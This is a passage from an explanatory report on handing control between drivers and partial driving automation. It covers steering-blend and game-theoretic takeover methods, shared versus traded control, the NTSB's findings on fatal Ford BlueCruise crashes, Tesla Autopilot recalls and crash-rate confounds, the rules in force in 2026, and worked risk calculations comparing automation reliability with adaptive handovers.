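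In the simplest version, the driver's share of control, w, rises steadily from 0 to 1. Suppose the transition lasts five seconds on a gentle bend that requires turning the steering wheel 4 degrees. The driver, who has just looked up, turns the wheel too far and then overcorrects.

| Time | Driver's share | Driver's input | Car's input | Steering command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0% | 0° | 4° | 4.0° |
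| 1 s | 20% | 10° | 4° | 5.2° |
| 2 s | 40% | 8° | 4° | 5.6° |
| 3 s | 60% | 2° | 4° | 2.8° |
| 4 s | 80% | 5° | 4° | 4.8° |
| 5 s | 100% | 4° | 4° | 4.0° |

The driver's steering is off by as much as 6 degrees, but the blended command is never more than 1.6 degrees from what the bend requires. The same damping is dangerous when the driver is right and the car is wrong. If the driver sees a tyre in the lane after one second and turns the wheel 30 degrees to avoid it, the command is only 9.2 degrees. Like backup automation, a blend therefore has to yield at once to a driver who steers firmly. It also needs a steering system that lets a computer set the angle of the road wheels independently of the steering wheel.

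Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025), in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, change what each party is trying to achieve instead of mixing their inputs. Driver and car both apply force to the same steering wheel. The method models them as players in a game, each trying to keep a running cost low. In simplified form, the cost at each moment is:

cost = q × (tracking error)² + r × (steering effort)²

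Tracking error is how far the car is from the intended path, and q sets how much that error matters to a player. A player with a large q steers hard to correct even a small error, and one with a q of zero has no reason to steer. At each step, the computer finds a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of steering forces where neither player could lower their own cost by changing only their own force. The method hands over control by raising the driver's q and lowering the car's.

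Earlier work by Ludwig and colleagues changed these weights on a timetable. Shehmar and colleagues let them depend on how well the driver is doing:

driver's share = 1 − min(0.5 + k₁ × sideways error + k₂ × heading error, 1)

Here k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the method reacts to the car being off its path or pointing the wrong way. With no error, the driver and the car each have a share of 0.5. If the errors add 0.3 to the car's share, the driver's share falls to 0.2. The driver's share never exceeds 0.5 during the transition, but it jumps to 1 at the end, even if the driver is still struggling.

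To test the method, the team recorded ten people following a set path in a driving simulator and built a model of each person's steering from the recordings. They then simulated takeovers at 120 km/h with the models in place of the people. Each transition lasted five seconds and included a lane change, in some cases followed by a return to the original lane.

An instant switch gave the largest errors. In the double lane change, sharing control equally throughout the transition cut the error score by 10.6%. The adaptive method cut it the most, by a reported 14.4%. For one modelled driver, it also roughly halved the range of steering inputs compared with an instant switch.

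Some of that saving follows from the design, because the car keeps at least half the weight for the whole transition. The modelled drivers also knew the intended path, wanted to follow it and were attentive from the start, unlike someone who has just put down a phone. Shehmar and colleagues planned to test the method next with people taking over in real time.

Those tests should include a driver who has a good reason to leave the path. The method measures error against the car's planned route, so if the driver swerves around a tyre that the sensors have missed, the error grows and the car takes more authority when it should give the driver more.

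### Should driver and car steer together all the time?

A gradual transition uses shared control for a few seconds, but some researchers want the driver and the car to share the steering throughout the drive. They usually propose haptic shared control, in which the car adds guiding forces to a steering wheel that stays connected to the road wheels. The driver can feel which way the car is steering and follow or resist without switching the automation off. Most driving automation instead uses traded control, in which the driver supervises until it is time to take over.

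The main argument for sharing control is that drivers who can already feel through the steering wheel what the car is doing can respond sooner when the automation fails. In a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues (2008), the sensors failed without warning just before a curve. Everyone using traded control left the road, while drivers sharing the steering stayed in their lane. Continuous steering should also preserve drivers' skill and give them a better sense of what the automation can and cannot do.

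Critics reply that sharing control brings small benefits in ordinary driving and adds problems. Melman and colleagues (2017) found that on a narrow road, guiding forces reduced drivers' distance from the centre of the lane only from 8.7 cm to 7.4 cm. The drivers also went faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which may have cancelled out any gain in safety. When the forces are weak, drivers may not notice whether the system is on.

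The forces can also conflict. If the driver tries to change lanes while the car steers to stay in its lane, each pushes against the other. Better prediction of what the driver intends would make this rarer but could not prevent it entirely. Disagreement is also a problem under traded control, because the driver has to switch the automation off to steer differently. Petermeijer and colleagues (2022) compared shared and traded control on a test track, using a car that steered too close to a parked vehicle. Drivers sharing control felt the wheel resist when they corrected the steering, but still preferred this to taking over completely.

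In an emergency, keeping the driver involved can make a collision more likely. Bhardwaj and colleagues (2020) simulated a car that steered around a pedestrian. Shared control led to collisions even when the automation was right, because the driver also had to steer correctly. If we assume that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%, their results imply about 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies under traded control, compared with 55 under shared control with strong guiding forces and 228 with weak ones. However, traded control led to more collisions than shared control when the automation did nothing or steered the wrong way, so the comparison depends on how often the automation is wrong.

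Responsibility is harder to assign when the driver and the car are both steering. Under traded control, a record of the mode shows who was in charge at the time of a crash. Under shared control, an investigator would have to work out whose force moved the wheel and whether the driver could reasonably have resisted the car's force. The driver may get the blame anyway. When Beckers and colleagues (2022) asked people about a crash after a sudden automation failure, respondents blamed the driver rather than the manufacturer or the lawmakers.

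Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about driving conditions. Traded control works well where the car can detect its limits in advance and stop safely if nobody responds. Shared control makes more sense where failures are hard to predict and the driver may have to correct one immediately.

### Which designs fit Level 2 and Level 3?

Continuous shared steering fits Level 2, where the driver must be ready at every moment and may as well have their hands on the wheel. Like holding the wheel under ordinary supervised automation, it would probably help more when the car steers wrongly than when it misses an obstacle. Researchers have little evidence that sharing the steering keeps a driver's attention on the road during a long drive. Directional warnings also fit Level 2, for hazards the car detects too late for an ordinary takeover request.

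An adaptive time budget suits Level 3 but not Level 2, where the driver is supervising and isn't entitled to any notice. Spoken questions before a planned handover also suit Level 3. Because a Level 3 driver may be reading, continuous shared steering would defeat the purpose of the system, and traded control with an early request is the better choice.

A gradual transfer of steering could help at Level 3 once the driver is holding the wheel. Carmakers would have to decide when responsibility passes to the driver, because during a five-second transfer at 100 km/h the car travels 139 metres with the driver and the automation both steering.

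## What has happened with these systems on public roads?

Drivers have used supervised automation on public roads for more than ten years, in cars that combine steadily improving automation with a monitor that responds when the driver stops watching. In several fatal crashes, the car failed to react to something ahead, the driver did not notice, and the monitor either rated the driver as attentive or gave no warning in the last few seconds before impact. Researchers have not shown that Level 2 automation prevents more crashes than automatic emergency braking and similar features do, or that it causes more crashes overall.

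### From a glance away to a stopped car

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways. A small camera on the steering column tracks their eyes and head. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, describes the version in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). If the driver keeps looking away from the road, the car responds in stages:

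| Time looking away | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 5 s | Shows a message on the instrument display, with a chime unless the driver is already looking at that display |
| 8 s | Adds the chime if the driver has had only the message |
| Longer | Sounds a continuous alarm and adds a warning the driver can feel |
| Still no response | Brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it cannot see the lane lines |

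At 120 km/h, the car travels 167 metres before the first warning. BlueCruise also has a mode that requires hands on the wheel, in which a separate warning appears after 15 seconds without steering force.

Slowing the car is probably safer than forcing the driver to take back control, but a car doing 10 km/h in a motorway lane is a serious hazard to the traffic behind it.

Other systems add a lockout. Tesla's remedy for a 2023 recall, which Teslarati quotes, includes "eventual suspension" from automated steering for drivers who repeatedly fail to show that they are supervising. A lockout does little to correct the lapse that triggers it, but it gives drivers a reason to pay attention on later trips. Some drivers deliberately defeat attention checks, so a driver who gets no warnings may still be inattentive.

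### A Honda in the middle lane

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 75 mph (120 km/h) on an interstate in San Antonio, Texas. It hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda from about 400 metres away, or about 12 seconds at that speed. A driver ahead of the Ford had changed lanes to avoid the Honda. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

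Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden, needless braking endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was on and had no such limit, but it never triggered braking. It acts only when the combined camera and radar data indicate a hazard with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to react to a stopped vehicle at high speed in the dark.

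The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.0 to 1.6 seconds each, and at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitor restarted its five-second count whenever it detected at least 0.2 seconds of looking ahead, so it rated him as attentive with medium to high confidence. It had warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, but a brief look up ended each warning.

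The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Most of the long look that triggered the first warning came before that period, so the recorded data account for only about 10 to 13 seconds of the estimate. Even so, he spent much of his last kilometre looking away, and the monitor could not add his glances together.

### Two stopped cars in a work zone

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone on an interstate in Philadelphia. It hit a car whose driver had apparently stopped to help someone with a broken-down vehicle, and pushed the car into that vehicle. The drivers of both stopped vehicles died. One was standing in the road, and the other was getting out of his car.

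This time the Ford recorded what its sensors detected. They first identified a stationary vehicle in the car's path 0.4 seconds before impact, from 15 metres away. That detection had the lowest of six confidence levels, and emergency braking required the highest. The car requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to respond. Another car had swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before, but the Ford recorded too little data to show whether that car had blocked its view.

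The Ford's driver had been drinking and had used cannabis. Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the monitor warned her to look at the road, but for the last five seconds it recorded her eyes as on the road and rated her as attentive with high confidence. A picture its camera took two seconds before impact showed her holding a dark object that was probably a phone. Investigators tested a similar car and found that the monitor could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in the same line of sight. The monitor was also not built to detect alcohol or drowsiness.

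Speed made the crash much harder to avoid, because braking to a stop from 72 mph takes about 2.6 times the distance it takes from 45 mph. Ford offers cruise control that follows speed limits, but drivers can set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, and BlueCruise does not require it. A lower speed limit in a work zone does not by itself turn off hands-free driving.

Ford said the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN story carried by KVIA. That is little reassurance, because it means a car working as designed can drive into a stopped vehicle at 75 mph while its monitor rates the driver as attentive.

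The NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, require better driver monitors in all new Level 2 cars. It also asked Ford to improve its own, and to stop drivers from using BlueCruise with emergency braking turned off. Europe's main consumer crash-testing programme, Euro NCAP, already has stricter requirements for cars that want its top ratings:

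| | Ford's 2022 monitor | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| First warning for one long look away | After 5 s | After 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Warning after a total of 10 s within 30 s |
| Look at the road needed to restart the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Phone held in front of the driver | Not detected | Must be detected |

Under the Euro NCAP rules, none of the San Antonio driver's last three looks at the road would have restarted the count. A system that followed those rules might therefore have warned him again before the crash, depending on where he looked in the seconds that Ford's data do not cover. The rules would probably have helped more in Philadelphia, where nothing met the monitor's conditions for a warning. But an impaired driver may respond badly even to a well-timed warning.

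### The earlier Autopilot crash

The NTSB had earlier investigated a March 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, in which Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane and towards the barrier between the motorway and an exit. The car sped up to about 71 mph and hit the barrier, killing the driver, who had been playing a game on his phone. Autopilot estimated the driver's attention from the force on the steering wheel. It detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash, and it had last warned him more than 15 minutes earlier.

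After that crash, the NTSB again recommended that six carmakers whose systems relied on steering force alone find a better way to check that drivers were engaged. Ford's camera was a response to this problem, and the NTSB considers monitoring both gaze and steering force an improvement. The San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes show that a camera system also needs sensible rules for interpreting its images.

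### Two million recalled Teslas

NHTSA investigated Autopilot from August 2021 to April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, analysed 956 reported crashes. The investigators set aside 489 of them, mostly because there was too little information, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

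| Type of crash | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 | 45% |
| The car left the road on a wet or slippery surface | 145 | 31% |
| The driver accidentally switched off the automated steering and the car left the road | 111 | 24% |

These 467 crashes killed 14 people and injured 54. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined strong control of the car with weak checks on the driver, which led people to trust it more than they should. NHTSA did not compare the number of crashes with the distance people drove using Autopilot, so the figures do not give a crash rate. Drivers' failure to notice hazards is only part of the problem, because almost a quarter of these crashes began with a handover that the driver had not meant to start.

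In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2.03 million of its US cars with Autopilot. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings, additional checks on drivers and the lockout described earlier. By the end of 2025, 98.8% of the cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

That figure counts the cars that received the update and does not measure whether drivers became more attentive. Four months after the recall began, NHTSA opened a second investigation to determine whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 further crashes of the same three types in updated cars, along with concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. These crashes do not prove that the update failed, because NHTSA did not report how many to expect without it. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers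 could easily reverse it, so that part was least likely to reach the inattentive drivers who needed it.

NHTSA has since begun investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's supervised system for city streets as well as motorways. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) describes the investigation, which covers 2.88 million cars and was opened in October 2025 after 58 reports of traffic violations. In six of the reported crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. A supervising driver has little time to prevent this, because the car may seem about to brake until it is almost at the line.

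Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in federal records that listed one of Tesla's systems as engaged. Parts of those records are redacted, so outsiders can't easily judge what role the automation played.

### Do Level 2 cars crash less?

Insurance data allow comparisons of large numbers of cars. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation. They found little evidence that the automation prevented crashes, although there is good evidence that features such as automatic emergency braking do. Studies like these usually record whether a car has a system but not whether it was on when the car crashed. Including all the miles people drive by hand could therefore hide a modest benefit or harm on motorways.

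Studies of drivers on real roads show more clearly how behaviour changes. According to the NTSB's summary of this research, people using Level 2 automation handle phones and other devices more than when driving manually, and look away from the road for longer at a time. This suggests a higher risk but does not measure it, because drivers may look away longest on empty, straight roads, and the automation may prevent some of the lane drifting that would otherwise result.

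Tesla regularly publishes how many miles its cars travel per crash with automation on and compares the figure with the US average. But drivers use Level 2 automation mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. If drivers had 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 on other roads, and automation made no difference on either, cars would still travel further per crash with automation on than the average, because more of those miles would be on motorways.

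| | Share of miles on motorways | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| With automation | 95% | 0.575 |
| Ordinary driving | 30% | 1.55 |

The automation prevents no crashes, but it appears to prevent 63% of them. In *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data*, transport researcher Noah Goodall found a similar effect in Tesla's figures. Teslas using Autopilot seemed to have 43% fewer crashes than those with less automation switched on. After he adjusted for the amount of motorway driving, the difference shrank to 10%.

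Other differences can distort the comparison. A company may count only crashes that set off an airbag, while national figures include any crash reported to the police. Teslas are newer than the average car, with better brakes and crash avoidance, and their owners are not typical drivers. Drivers also tend to take over when the road gets difficult, so the harder miles count as manual driving.

Comparing carmakers is also difficult. Since 2021, NHTSA has required them to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on in the 30 seconds before the crash. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while Ford had reported 35 and nine other carmakers fewer than 10 each. Level 2 automation is too common for differences in crashes alone to explain that gap. A study of nine other large carmakers found that 54% of their 2023 models had lane centring, which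 is paired with adaptive cruise control.

The NTSB thinks much of the gap comes from how companies learn about crashes. The company that is best at detecting crashes therefore looks the most dangerous. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, and 83% of its reports came from that data. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called.

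### Handovers that laboratories miss

Owners describe a much wider range of handovers than most takeover experiments, in which the car sounds an alarm and the driver responds. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Autopilot or Full Self-Driving about why they or the car switched the automation off. A program then counted how often certain words for each reason appeared close together in the transcripts.

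| Reason for switching off | Mentions |
|---|---|
| The driver expected the automation to fail | 138 |
| Bad weather or poor visibility | 75 |
| A passenger was uncomfortable | 28 |
| The car braked sharply and unexpectedly | 25 |
| The car detected that the driver was not monitoring it | 19 |
| Other road users might become confused or angry | 12 |
| The driver accidentally used the wrong amount of force on the wheel | 10 |

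The counts show what people talked about, not how often each event happens. Nordhoff recruited participants through online Tesla communities, and 91% were men, so they probably knew the systems better than most owners do. Still, many of them took over before anything went wrong. These handovers are probably safer than those in laboratories, because the driver is already watching and chooses when to take over. But a driver who brakes because a passenger is nervous or someone behind is getting impatient is responding to social pressure, which simulator alarms don't reproduce.

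Accidental handovers are more worrying. A supervising driver has to keep some force on the wheel for the monitor to detect, but too much force switches the automated steering off. If the cruise control stays on, the car still holds its speed, and the driver may not realise that nobody is steering. The interviews contain only ten mentions of accidental switching, yet it accounts for 111 of the crashes in NHTSA's analysis. It may usually be a minor nuisance that becomes dangerous when the driver fails to notice.

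Cars with several modes also switch between them often. In the two minutes before the Philadelphia crash, BlueCruise went from standby to off, back to standby, then to its hands-on mode and then to hands-free, within 27 seconds. In San Antonio, the car twice changed from hands-free to hands-on during ten minutes of the trip. The driver put force on the wheel within two seconds each time, so these handovers went well. The records do not show whether the driver or the car started each change.

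Better displays may not be enough to prevent confusion about the active mode. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) had 16 people drive a Volvo on a public road near Gothenburg. The car offered real Level 2 automation, and a hidden driver in the back seat simulated Level 3. Each participant used two displays, one of which the researchers designed to clarify the driver's current responsibilities. Drivers confused the modes and made other errors with both displays. The researchers concluded that much of the problem came from what drivers believed about automation before they got into the car.

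In an earlier experiment, reported in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) trained 96 drivers, describing a car's steering automation as either more or less capable. The description was wrong for half of them. On public roads, drivers who had been led to expect more were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, however well the car actually steered.

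The drivers then went to a test track, where the car either left its lane or suddenly came up behind a slow vehicle. Neither the training nor the car's ability affected how fast they responded. Several drivers in every group left the braking for the slow vehicle to the cruise control, much as the Volvo drivers had waited for their cars to act. Afterwards, the drivers kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more, but their trust in the car did not change significantly. The experiment was too short to show whether the extra caution lasted.

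Marketing can shape expectations as strongly as training. Nordhoff cites a survey by Teoh that compared the names of five Level 2 systems. People who saw the name "Autopilot" were the most likely to think it safe to take their hands off the wheel or do something else while driving.

### The rules at the end of 2026

Many countries outside the United States apply UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024 and covers Level 2 systems under the name "driver control assistance systems". The regulation makes the driver responsible throughout. It requires the car to check that the driver is engaged, give increasingly strong warnings if not, and finally stop if the driver does not respond. Amendments in 2025 allowed hands-free driving on motorways and manoeuvres that the car starts by itself. The European Union has also required a distraction warning in every new car since July 2026,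 with or without Level 2 automation.

China has moved towards binding rules for Level 2 as well. In April 2025, after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems can do. That September, it published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, which it proposed to apply to new models from 2027. The draft would require cars to detect both when drivers take their hands off the wheel and when they look away.

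The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitors. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mainly acts after the fact, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. It has continued research on monitoring, but in 2025 it dropped a plan that could have led to a requirement for Level 2 cars to record what their automation was doing before a crash. The NTSB had been asking for such records since 2017.

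The federal rule most relevant to the BlueCruise crashes requires new cars to brake automatically for vehicles ahead at speeds of up to 90 mph. The NTSB says the rule's tests cover circumstances like those in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Large carmakers were due to comply by September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving them until September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). In the agency's preliminary tests, 2025 models still could not consistently avoid a collision at high speed or in poor light. For several more years, a driver supervising a car on a motorway at night may therefore be the only protection against hitting a stopped vehicle.

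## Which strategy leaves less risk from handovers?

Making automation more reliable reduces the risk unless drivers' chance of failing to recover rises faster than the failure rate falls. Adaptive automation adds handovers of its own, so it reduces the risk only if it removes more risk than those handovers add, which becomes harder as the automation improves. Researchers have measured some of the numbers needed to compare the two strategies, but not the most important ones.

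### Fewer failures, worse recovery

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Its figures are illustrative. The risk per kilometre is the rate at which the automation fails, multiplied by the chance that the driver does not recover:

risk = failure rate × chance of non-recovery

| Distance between failures | Chance of non-recovery | Unrecovered failures per million km |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 5% | 50 |
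| 5,000 km | 30% | 60 |
| 10,000 km | 30% | 30 |
| 20,000 km | 100% | 50 |

In the second row, failures are five times rarer than in the first, but drivers are six times as likely not to recover, so the risk is higher. If failures are ten times rarer and drivers are still six times as likely not to recover, the risk is lower than in the first row.

Let f₁ and p₁ be the failure rate and the chance of non-recovery before an improvement, and f₂ and p₂ the values after it. The risk falls if f₂p₂ is less than f₁p₁, which is the same as:

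p₂ / p₁ < f₁ / f₂

Greater reliability therefore lowers the risk unless non-recovery grows by a larger factor than failures shrink. As the last row shows, once failures are more than 20 times rarer than at the start, the risk is lower even if the driver never recovers.

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, use the same product to analyse prototypes with a test driver at the wheel, and suggest a similar approach for cars on sale. Based on hypothetical curves, they expect the most dangerous stage to come midway through development, when failures are still fairly common but too rare to keep the driver alert.

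One failure rate for the whole car can hide large differences between its functions. Koopman's *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* compares a car that stops at half of all stop signs with one that stops at 999 in a row and misses the next. Over 1,000 signs, the first car misses 500. If its wary driver fails to correct one miss in 1,000, the car runs an average of 0.5 signs. The second car misses only one sign, but it is more dangerous if its driver has more than a 50% chance of not reacting, which is plausible for someone who has stopped looking for stop signs.

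### The cost of extra handovers

Adaptive automation is meant to make drivers more likely to recover when the automation fails. Suppose a car's automation fails once every 10,000 km, and adaptive automation cuts the share of unrecovered failures from 30% to 10%. That prevents 20 unrecovered failures per million kilometres. If it also adds a handover every 50 km, there are 20,000 extra handovers over the same distance, so adaptive automation reduces the risk only if fewer than one in 1,000 of them goes wrong.

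In general, adaptive automation pays if:

extra handovers per km × chance that each goes wrong < failure rate × reduction in non-recovery

The right-hand side shrinks as the automation becomes more reliable, while the number of extra handovers stays the same.

| Distance between failures | Unrecovered failures prevented per million km | Extra handovers that may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 200 | 1 in 100 |
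| 10,000 km | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 km | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |

The two strategies therefore combine badly if adaptive automation switches control often. A timer that gives the driver the steering for one minute after every six minutes of automation would hand over control about every 12 km at 100 km/h. For the car in the middle row, this is acceptable only if fewer than one in 4,300 of those handovers go wrong. The assumed improvement in recovery is also optimistic, because ten minutes of manual driving had no clear effect on drowsiness ten minutes later.

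The calculation gives a bad handover the same weight as an unrecovered failure. If a bad handover usually means a wobble on an empty road, drivers could have many more of them before the benefit disappeared. The calculation also leaves out crashes that people cause while driving manually.

### Which numbers are known?

The failure rate is the easiest to measure. AAA's *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), a test by the American motoring organisation, recorded 533 notable events in heavy traffic, 451 of which required the driver to intervene. The most common event was a poor response to another vehicle cutting in. Events occurred on average every 2.3 miles (3.7 km) with hands-on systems and every 7.2 miles (11.6 km) with hands-off systems.

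These events were roughly 90 to 270 times as frequent as failures at the start of the illustrative calculation, but many were far less serious. In 71 of them, the car did not set off again after stopping. Traffic averaged only about 21 mph, so the figures do not apply to a fast motorway.

In the full report by AAA (2025), hands-off systems prompted drivers to put their hands back on the wheel every 5.5 miles (8.9 km), more than five times as often as the extra handovers assumed above. Frequent requests are therefore already part of supervised driving, although a driver who is watching the road should find them easier than taking over after using a tablet.

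The chance that a driver fails to recover is much less certain. The 30% in the calculation is close to the 28% of drivers who hit the obstacle in the experiments by Victor and colleagues, but those drivers faced one difficult event on a test track. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes a simulator study in which drivers responded more slowly to a silent failure and left their lane more often when they had been doing a visual search task. The study confirms that distraction makes recovery worse, but it doesn't show how often drivers fail to recover in ordinary driving.

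Nobody has measured how non-recovery changes with the failure rate on real roads, and the first condition depends on this. Researchers also don't know how often an extra handover goes wrong. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 goes wrong, they would need about 3,000 handovers without a bad one, but most takeover experiments have a few dozen participants. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* describes a statistical model that links the driver, the surroundings and the automation, but leaves predicting the probability of a collision or near miss to future work.

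We cannot tell from crash counts which strategy leaves less risk. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. A record month could mean that the automation failed more often, drivers recovered less often, or people used the systems for more miles.

### Severity and warning time

Engineers may fix common, mild failures before rare, severe ones. Suppose a car has 900 mild failures and 100 severe ones per million kilometres, and each failure the driver doesn't recover from does 1 unit of harm if mild and 20 if severe. If drivers fail to recover from 5% of each kind, the total harm is 45 + 100 = 145 units. If engineers then remove all the mild failures and drivers fail to recover from 30% of the severe ones, harm rises to 600 units, about four times as much. A carmaker that counted only unrecovered failures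 would still report an improvement, because their number falls from 50 to 30.

Some failures are too sudden for any driver to correct. Koopman cites a violent swerve and unexpected hard acceleration, and argues that carmakers should treat them as design defects instead of blaming the supervising driver. The driver's attention hardly affects the outcome of such failures, so making them rarer has almost no downside.

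Warning time can matter more than either the driver's attention or the total number of failures. If the car that fails once every 10,000 km could foresee 90% of its failures and request a takeover early enough for 99% of drivers to cope, 0.9 of these failures per million kilometres would go unrecovered. The other 10% of failures would come without warning, and if drivers did not recover from 30% of them, that would add another 3 per million kilometres. The total would be 3.9, compared with 10 under adaptive automation even if every extra handover goes perfectly.

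False alarms would add to this total, but not necessarily by much. If nine out of ten requests were unnecessary, the car would issue a request about every 1,100 km. Even if one in 1,000 of the unnecessary handovers went wrong, they would raise the total only from 3.9 to 4.7.

*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) tested a method of this kind. A program learned to recognise scenes that the driving software was likely to handle badly, and passed those scenes to a human. For the same amount of manual driving, this was safer than handing over at regular intervals. The result supports timing handovers by expected difficulty, but the benefit on the road would also depend on how well real drivers took over.

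### Other ways to keep drivers engaged

Cabrall and colleagues compare a wider set of proposals in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (2019), grouping them into six solution areas that affect different parts of the risk calculation.

| Solution area | Example | Intended effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervisory role | Leave steering or speed to the driver, or build a car that needs no driver | No reliance on a supervisor |
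| Reduce the time spent supervising | Limit how long the automation stays on | Better recovery, but more handovers |
| Change how the role feels | Let drivers feel in control while automation helps in the background | Better recovery |
| Train or reward drivers | Award points for good driving | Better recovery |
| Support the driver's understanding | Show clearly what the automation is doing | Better recovery |
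| Use cues from the surroundings | Show how fast the gap to the car ahead is closing | Earlier recognition of failures |

The review also shows that these benefits are hard to get without side effects. In an experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley, people alternated between manual and automated control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. They performed better with shorter cycles but had to work harder. Price and colleagues varied how closely a simulated car kept to the middle of its lane to indicate how capable it was, and drivers adjusted their trust accordingly. A car that deliberately wandered in its lane might keep its driver alert, but it would be unpleasant to ride in and hard to sell.

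Across 34 publications on supervising automation, recommendations most often involved the driver's understanding or the surroundings. Fewer than 5% favoured avoiding supervision. This is weak evidence about its merits, because the reviewers had searched for ways of "keeping" attention or engagement, and only two of the publications concerned cars. Of the six kinds of recommendation, only avoiding supervision does not rely on a person staying attentive to a machine that usually works.

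The review discusses a study in which Banks and colleagues watched people use Tesla's Autopilot on the road. Like Seppelt and Victor before them, they concluded that drivers are protected only when they are either driving or not driving at all. The review names Ford and Waymo as companies that had decided to skip supervised automation. Ford now sells BlueCruise, a supervised system, which suggests that this decision is hard to maintain when competitors offer such systems.

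### A human driver with emergency intervention

A carmaker can also avoid making the person a supervisor by having them drive and adding automation that intervenes only in emergencies. Merat and Louw reproduce a 1951 list in which Paul Fitts and colleagues judged humans better at improvising and machines better at responding quickly and repeating routine tasks. With emergency-only automation, the machine does the dull job of waiting for a rare event, which supervised automation gives to the person.

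Suppose a human driver has one crash serious enough to set off an airbag every million kilometres, about the rate on the city streets where Waymo operates. If emergency intervention prevents 40% of these crashes, 0.6 per million kilometres remain. If it also brakes needlessly once every 100,000 km, and one in 100 of those events causes a similar crash, the total rises to 0.7. To match that, no more than about one in 43 failures could end in such a crash for the car with 30 unrecovered failures per million kilometres. For the car that foresees most of its failures, the limit is about one in seven unrecovered failures. The human crash rate is probably lower on motorways, which would make both limits stricter.

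Drivers are unlikely to rely on a system that acts only at the last moment. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) gives the example of emergency braking that starts 0.8 seconds before a collision. Braking this late also has limited benefit, especially at high speed. If the obstacle is stationary and the car brakes at 8 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h slows to about 14 km/h before impact, but one travelling at 100 km/h slows only to about 73 km/h. At motorway speeds the system has to act earlier, when it is less certain of the danger and the driver may be about to swerve.

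Automatic steering could avoid some of the remaining crashes. De Winter estimates that in the simulated pedestrian emergencies, it would still outperform shared steering even if it steered into danger a quarter of the time. That estimate assumes there is an emergency, so it leaves out false alarms on a clear road. It also comes from an experiment in which the driver's steering wheel was disconnected during the manoeuvre. In a related experiment, people holding a working wheel often would not let the automation steer.

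Drivers also accept some interventions more readily than others. Inagaki and Sheridan describe simulator experiments in which drivers accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. The drivers were reluctant to let the car block a lane change, even though blocking prevented more accidents than a warning did. A carmaker could therefore combine automatic braking with steering resistance that the driver can overcome.

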